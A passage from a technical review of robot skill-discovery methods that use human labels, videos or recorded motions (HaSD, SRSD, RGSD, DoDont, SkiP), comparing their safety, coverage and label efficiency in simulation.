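SMERL's results worsened more than HaSD's as the number of labels fell. Hussonnois and colleagues attribute this to SMERL first optimising the learned reward, which is a poor guide when there are few labels. An error in the reward model affects SMERL twice, because the agent first trains towards behaviour that the model rewards too highly, and the diversity reward then applies only to trajectories that score nearly as well under the same model. If the model's reward is too high in one corner of the room, the skills can end up as different ways of going to that corner.

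HaSD's diversity reward doesn't depend on the labels and applies to every skill from the start. An overrated behaviour attracts a skill only if α times the extra learned reward exceeds the diversity reward the skill would lose. At α = 0.2, for example, a corner that is overrated by 3 attracts only skills that would lose less than 0.6 by going there. A skill whose code points the other way would lose more, so it doesn't change direction. With very few useful labels, HaSD therefore behaves roughly like LSD, which learns varied skills without regard to hazards.

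The diversity reward doesn't protect against every error in the reward model. If the model fails to penalise a hazard on a skill's direct route, both parts of HaSD's reward encourage the skill to cross it.

### Reaching goals with the learned skills

Hussonnois and colleagues tested whether the skills are useful by setting a downstream task in the same room. The agent starts at a random safe point and has to reach another. A controller picks a skill at every step and earns a reward only when the agent arrives. The controller receives no information about the hazards, so any caution has to come from the skills. The table gives averages over nine training runs, each tested on 1,000 goals.

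| Skills learned with | Goals reached | Hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| LSD (diversity alone) | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| SMERL, learned reward | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| SMERL, true reward | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD reached nearly as many goals as LSD with 44% less hazard cost. This is the best evidence that preferences learned during skill discovery carry over to a later task. But the controller could still combine HaSD's skills into routes that crossed hazards, so strict safety would also require penalising hazards in the later task.

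SMERL with the learned reward had the lowest hazard cost but missed almost a third of the goals. The learned reward explains only some of these misses, because SMERL missed about a quarter of the goals even with the true reward. Hussonnois and colleagues suggest that its skills covered too little of the room. The true reward in skill discovery is higher when the agent goes far from wherever it starts, but the controller has to reach both near and far goals. A set of skills that are all nearly optimal for one reward may not include the movements needed for another task.

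The low hazard cost can also be misleading, since an agent that never left a safe corner would have none. Hussonnois and colleagues rank each method on both measures and add the ranks. HaSD comes first with a total of 4, and LSD and SMERL with the learned reward are joint second with 5. Adding ranks treats a one-point difference in goals reached the same as a 23-point difference, so the separate figures are more informative.

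The main gap in this test is that it doesn't vary the number of labels. With 40 labels, HaSD's alignment was about the same as LSD's, so its hazard cost would probably be close to LSD's too, but nobody has measured it. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) later varied the number of labels, using a different kind of label, and found that skills did worse on downstream tasks as the number fell from 1,400 to 40.

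### Robots that hardly explored

HaSD also depends on the diversity reward working. Hussonnois and colleagues tested HaSD in a square room with four hazards, using five simulated robots: a simple point robot, a racing car, an ordinary car, and two four-legged robots, Doggo and Ant. For the point robot and the racing car, the results resembled those in the circular room. For the ordinary car, Doggo and Ant, LSD failed to learn relevant skills, and the skills it did learn covered little of the room.

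These skills had a low hazard cost because the robots hardly moved, so they would have looked successful if judged on safety alone. In HaSD, the diversity reward also failed to make these three robots explore, so their skills depended mostly on the learned reward. Robots that don't explore also give people little variety to compare.

The study doesn't establish why LSD failed. The method can work on four-legged robots, since Park and colleagues' Ant travelled far in nearly every direction with it. The robots' sensors may be part of the explanation. Hussonnois and colleagues found that the sensor readings of distance to the hazards disrupted LSD's reward, so they hid those readings from φ, but other parts of the state could also have disrupted the reward.

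In another room, the preferences favoured moving a box as far as possible. On all five robots, HaSD's skills pushed the box over more of the room than LSD's did. LSD's training didn't favour moving the box over moving the robot itself, so this comparison shows that the labels supplied useful information, but not that HaSD is the best way to use them.

### An hour of human labels

A program supplied the labels in all the CDP experiments and nearly all the HaSD experiments. In the one test of HaSD with human preferences, the researchers themselves gave 1,400 labels in an hour, or one about every 2.6 seconds. This is nearly twice the rate Ibarz and colleagues assumed for Atari.

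The labelers could work quickly because they judged still images of the agent's path. Such an image can show whether the agent entered a hazard in a flat room, but it wouldn't show whether a humanoid was carrying a glass on its back. Judging that from video would take longer.

Hussonnois and colleagues labelled segments from earlier HaSD runs, fitted a reward model to their choices, and used that model in place of a person to label pairs during a new run. On a measure that combines coverage and alignment, the resulting skills were about as good as those learned with labels from the true reward. The researchers attribute the remaining difference largely to noise, including errors in the first reward model that may have carried over to the second.

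This result is encouraging, but the test was easier than live labelling in one respect, because the earlier runs had already produced varied skills and so the labels covered the kind of behaviour that the new agent would learn. A person starting a new project would have no such collection of skills. The test was also harder in one respect, because a person watching the new agent could have corrected behaviour that the first reward model misjudged, whereas new labels from that model would only repeat its mistakes.

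The labellers also knew the task and had chosen the preference they were expressing. Other people might disagree about how much risk is worth taking to cover more ground. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) learns skills from many people's preferences and tries to preserve the criteria they share when the skills are reused. Yang replaces human labels with scores that foundation models (large models trained on broad data) give each state, and uses the scores to re-weight the diversity reward. The cheetah robot then learned to move without flipping or rolling. The number of human labels no longer limits the skills, but they now depend on the foundation model's scores. Visual reward models built on similar networks confused one drawer with another.

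## Skill sets with many behaviours: what uneven labels and reference motions leave out

In the HaSD experiments, every label in a room expressed the same preference, such as travelling far while avoiding the hazards. But people often want several behaviours from one robot. A football robot has to run, turn and kick, and asking someone whether a good run is better than a good kick reveals little about either.

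In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois and colleagues replace the comparison with a name. A person watches a single clip and either names the behaviour in it or marks it as irrelevant. Their method, SRSD, uses these names as follows:

1. The agent explores without labels, earning rewards for reaching unfamiliar states and for making its skills easy to tell apart.
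2. A person names the behaviour in a selection of 25-step clips.
3. A network learns to predict the names. It gives each name a score at every step and adds up the scores over the clip, much as a reward model adds up rewards.
4. Each skill's code includes the name of one wanted behaviour. The agent earns an extra reward for steps that the network assigns to that name, and the weight of this reward grows as labels come in.

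Each behaviour gets an equal share of the codes, which discourages the skills from all settling on the easiest one.

### How often a label is informative

Hussonnois and colleagues argue that names scale better than comparisons as the number of behaviours grows. Suppose a share p of all clips is irrelevant and the rest divide evenly among n wanted behaviours. A random clip then shows a wanted behaviour with probability 1 − p, whatever n is.

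For comparisons, they assume that someone first picks a target behaviour and then draws two clips at random. The pair is informative about the target only if one clip shows it and the other doesn't. Each clip shows it with probability q = (1 − p)/n, so the probability of an informative pair is

$$2q(1-q)$$

which falls roughly as 1/n. (The published proof omits the factor of 2 because it counts only pairs in which the first clip shows the target, but this doesn't affect the scaling.) The table applies the argument to 1,400 labels when half of all clips are irrelevant.

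| Wanted behaviours | Informative names | Informative comparisons | Informative names per behaviour | Informative comparisons per behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 37.5% | 350 | 263 |
| 4 | 50% | 21.9% | 175 | 77 |
| 8 | 50% | 11.7% | 88 | 21 |
| 16 | 50% | 6.1% | 44 | 5 |

As the number of behaviours n grows, a fixed set of labels leaves fewer for each behaviour, even when the labels are names. But the number per behaviour falls as 1/n for names and roughly as 1/n² for comparisons.

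The 1/n comes mostly from picking the target behaviour first and then drawing pairs of clips without knowing what they show. A program could instead draw two clips first and then ask about a behaviour that appears in only one of them. With 16 behaviours, 73% of random pairs would contain such a behaviour. The program would need to know roughly what each clip shows, but SRSD trains a network to predict this and uses it to choose clips. A similar network could choose pairs for comparison.

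Contrary to the argument, two clips of the same behaviour can also be informative. Comparing two runs can show which one is better, which naming both of them "running" cannot do. Names seem better suited to getting a wide range of behaviours, and comparisons to improving each one.

### From two to sixteen targets

Hussonnois and colleagues tested the argument in a circular room, where each wanted behaviour was travelling to a particular sector. They used 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 sectors, extended HaSD so that each sector had its own preferences, and sampled 1,000 skills after training. HaSD became considerably less able to cover all the sectors once there were four or more, while SRSD covered them more evenly and consistently.

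This agrees with the theory, but the experiment compares two whole methods, so SRSD's way of choosing clips may explain part of the gap. The sectors are also similar to one another, which suits the assumption that behaviours are evenly spread.

The advantage was less clear on four simulated robots with four wanted behaviours each. SRSD and HaSD did not differ significantly before further training on individual tasks, but after it SRSD was significantly more likely than not to beat HaSD on a randomly chosen task. The labels also came from the rewards for the tasks the researchers later used to test the skills. These results show that labels can prepare a robot for tasks they describe, but they don't show how well it would do on other tasks.

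### The behaviours that random clips miss

Robots don't show all behaviours equally often. When Hussonnois and colleagues chose clips at random, more than half of the labels went to irrelevant behaviour. Only 15% of the labels for the four-legged robot named a wanted behaviour, and 2% for the one-legged Hopper. With 1,400 labels, that 2% leaves 28 to cover four behaviours. The choice of clips can therefore matter more than whether the labels are names or comparisons.

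SRSD's *active sampling* draws a large batch of clips, predicts the behaviour in each, and discards those it predicts to be irrelevant. It then takes up to the same number of clips from each remaining behaviour. This raised the share of labels on wanted behaviour to more than 50% for every robot, and to 79% for the two-legged walker.

The labels also became more evenly spread. Hussonnois and colleagues measured this with Jain's fairness index:

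$$\text{fairness}=\frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i x_i^2}$$

Here xᵢ is the number of labels for behaviour i. The index is 1 if all n behaviours have the same number, and 1/n if one behaviour has all the labels. If two of four behaviours have 100 labels each and the other two have none, the index is 0.5. Active sampling raised the index, found examples of every wanted behaviour and improved the resulting skills.

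Active sampling depends on the network that the labels are supposed to improve. If the network misclassifies an early, clumsy kick as irrelevant movement, it discards the clip before anyone can correct the error. Including a few random clips in each batch would be a simple precaution.

### Fewer labels and disputed names

Although SRSD's skills got worse as the budget fell from 1,400 labels to 40, they still did better without further training than skills from ComSD, a method that uses no labels. This is a good result, because 40 labels are only ten per wanted behaviour even if none go to irrelevant clips. But the comparison combines the scores from all the tasks, so it doesn't show whether SRSD still learned every behaviour with 40 labels.

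The researchers also labelled clips from the four-sector room themselves. They gave 400 labels in 12 sessions of a minute and a half, or about one every 2.7 seconds. This is close to the pace of the human comparisons for HaSD, so naming a behaviour didn't take noticeably longer than making a comparison. In both tests, the labellers judged still images of the agent's path.

The human labels disagreed with the program's 30% of the time, partly because people often accepted paths that ended just outside a sector, while the program rejected them. The skills learned from the human labels still looked similar to those learned from the program's. The exact boundary of a sector hardly matters here, but a similar disagreement over whether a movement counts as running or falling could matter much more.

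In a separate simulation on the robots, making 10% of the labels wrong did limited harm. When more than 50% were wrong, performance before further training dropped sharply.

### Recorded motions for a humanoid

A person can only name behaviour that appears in a clip. This is a serious limit for a humanoid with many joints, because random exploration rarely produces anything recognisable. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated humanoid whose every action is specified by 69 numbers. Skills learned without examples were mostly unstructured movement, with the arms, legs and head moving independently.

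Their method, RGSD, starts from 20 recordings of people walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. It has two stages:

1. A network learns to map each moment of a recording to a direction in a 16-dimensional space. Training pulls moments from the same recording towards one direction and pushes different recordings apart.
2. The network's directions become codes for skills. In 70% of training runs, the code is the direction of a recording, and the agent learns to imitate it. In the other 30%, the code is a random direction, and the agent learns a new skill.

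The reward is the same in both cases. Apart from constants, it is the cosine of the angle between the skill's code z and the direction μ(s) of the agent's current state:

$$r(s,z)\propto \mu(s)^\top z$$

When z is the direction of a recorded run, the reward is highest in states that resemble that run. Random directions lie between or beyond those of the recordings, so they produce other movements. The agent always begins in a pose from a recording, and imitation ends early if the agent strays too far from the recording.

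This is a form of DIAYN's reward, which skills can earn by differing only slightly. Rewarding distance could encourage larger differences, but Rho and colleagues found that distance-based rewards don't suit repetitive movements. In walking, the body returns to the same pose after every cycle, so the net change in pose is zero. Adding the robot's position to its state would solve this problem, but the robot could then earn the reward by travelling in different directions, whatever gait it used.

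### Trading imitation for variation

After training, a user can choose how closely the humanoid follows a recording. RGSD samples codes around the recording's direction, and a concentration setting κ determines how tightly they cluster. In 16 dimensions, a typical code lies about 7° from the recording's direction at κ = 1,000, 22° at κ = 100 and 47° at κ = 20. When Rho and colleagues tried these three values on three recordings, the humanoid stayed close to the recorded movement at high κ. Its paths varied more at low κ but kept the same general style.

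For example, it learned to sidestep while turning by different amounts and to punch at different targets. The main text describes a single recorded sidestep, to the right, but the list of recordings also includes one to the left, so the examples already covered both directions, though the turns may be new.

RGSD also reproduced the recordings well. In four of the five groups of movements, its body positions were closer to the recorded ones than those of the imitation method Meta-Motivo. But Meta-Motivo scored better in four of the five groups on a measure of naturalness that compares the overall distribution of poses and ignores their timing.

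The methods differed most on codes near a recording. Around the walking recordings, the distance between generated and recorded movement rose from 1.4 to 15.5 for CALM, another imitation method, while RGSD's scores stayed stable. CALM and Meta-Motivo train only on the codes of the recordings, so they have no practice with nearby ones. To learn varied skills, the agent therefore needed to practise with codes between the examples, as well as having varied examples.

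This mattered when a controller used the skills to reach goals in a 20-metre-wide arena. Most methods reached nearly all the goals when they could move in any style. When the task required sidestepping or moving backwards, only RGSD consistently did so. CALM reached the goals by running forwards, and Meta-Motivo moved backwards only if the goal was behind it. Reaching a goal in front while moving backwards required turning, but the sideways and backward recordings contained no turns. RGSD took a long detour to reach such a goal.

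Rho and colleagues did not vary the number or quality of the recordings, so it isn't clear how many RGSD needs or how a bad one would affect it. Nothing in the reward distinguishes good recordings from bad ones. If a recording showed a person stumbling, the humanoid would learn to stumble and then practise variations on it. Rho and colleagues leave combining separate skills, such as walking while punching, to future work.

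### A few videos of what to do and what to avoid

Examples of bad behaviour can tell an agent which variations to leave out. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, usually used four videos of wanted behaviour and four of unwanted behaviour. A classifier learns to estimate the probability p̂(s, s′) that a step from state s to state s′ comes from a wanted video. Their method, DoDont, multiplies the diversity reward by this probability:

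$$r=\hat p(s,s')\,(\varphi(s')-\varphi(s))^\top z$$

Suppose a direct route through a hazard has a diversity reward of 1.0 and a detour has 0.8. If the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, multiplying makes their rewards 0.10 and 0.72, so the agent takes the detour. HaSD instead adds the learned reward to the diversity reward. In a test where the left side of the environment was hazardous, none of the additive versions that Kim and colleagues tried performed as well as multiplication, though more careful tuning might have closed the gap.

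Multiplication opens a possible loophole, because a step back no longer has to cancel a step forward. With DoDont, an agent could run forward for a reward of 0.9 and roll back for a penalty of only 0.1, gaining 0.8 while ending where it started. Another version of DoDont avoids this by using p̂ to limit how far each step can move φ, but agents learned more slowly with it. The loophole doesn't seem to have caused trouble in the running tests, where DoDont's skills covered more ground than those learned without videos.

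On a four-legged robot, the diversity reward alone mostly produced rolling. Adding videos of running and random movement taught the robot to run upright in all directions, although the videos showed only a few. The robot took its style of movement from the videos, while the diversity reward led it to vary its direction.

Kim and colleagues also tested how many videos the method needs. With just one wanted and one unwanted video, the robot learned to run in several directions. In a second test, they kept the classifier but raised every probability below 0.5 to 0.5, so unwanted behaviour still earned at least half of its diversity reward. The robot's running got worse at first and took a long time to recover. This shows that a strong penalty for unwanted behaviour matters, but not what would happen without any unwanted videos, since the classifier had still learned from them.

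The DoDont experiments didn't include lower-quality videos. The videos of desired running came from expert policies trained on the true reward for more than 2 million steps, while most of the videos of undesired behaviour showed random movement. Someone who needs DoDont because nobody can write the true reward would have to get good videos some other way. Mediocre running would also be harder for the classifier to distinguish from bad running.

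With so few videos, the classifier can also learn the wrong feature. Some of the simulated floors changed colour from place to place to help the agent see where it was. Kim and colleagues used plain floors when teaching a style of movement, because the classifier might otherwise have relied on the floor's colour instead of the robot's movement. Relying on colour would be another case of reward misidentification, and four videos of running in a few directions would do little to prevent it.

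### Sorting a mixed collection

Large collections of robot data rarely come with good and bad behaviour already separated. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Skill Preferences*, simulated such a collection by mixing 601 expert trajectories of a robot arm in a kitchen with 601 random ones. Their method, SkiP, has two phases:

1. A labeller marks 10% of the trajectories, about 120, as wanted or unwanted. A classifier learns from these labels, and SkiP then learns skills from the whole collection, weighting each trajectory by the probability that it is wanted. Each skill produces a sequence of ten actions.
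2. An agent learns to combine these skills for a particular task, using preference labels on its behaviour.

Suppose the classifier gives every expert trajectory a probability of 0.95 and every random one 0.05. The random trajectories make up half the collection but only 5% of the weight, so the skills mostly reproduce expert movement.

Without the labels in the first phase, the agent solved none of the six kitchen tasks, even though it had the same preference labels in the second phase. With them, on five of the six tasks it eventually matched a method that had learned only from expert data and had the true reward. A small number of labels can therefore make an otherwise useless collection usable for learning skills. Most tasks needed another 300 to 1,000 labels in the second phase, and a version with three times as many labels did about equally well.

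But separating expert from random movement is one of the easiest filtering tasks, and a program supplied all the labels. Wang and colleagues did not vary the share of bad trajectories or include skilled attempts at the wrong task. A trajectory in which an arm smoothly opens the wrong cupboard looks much more like expert movement than random movement, so a classifier trained on this mixture would probably keep it.

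A filter can also remove variety. Suppose that only six of the 601 expert trajectories show the arm closing a cupboard. If the labelled 10% is a random sample, there is a 53% chance that it includes none of them. The classifier might still classify the movement as skilled because it resembles other expert behaviour. If the classifier filters it out, the skills will lack that movement even though the collection contained it.
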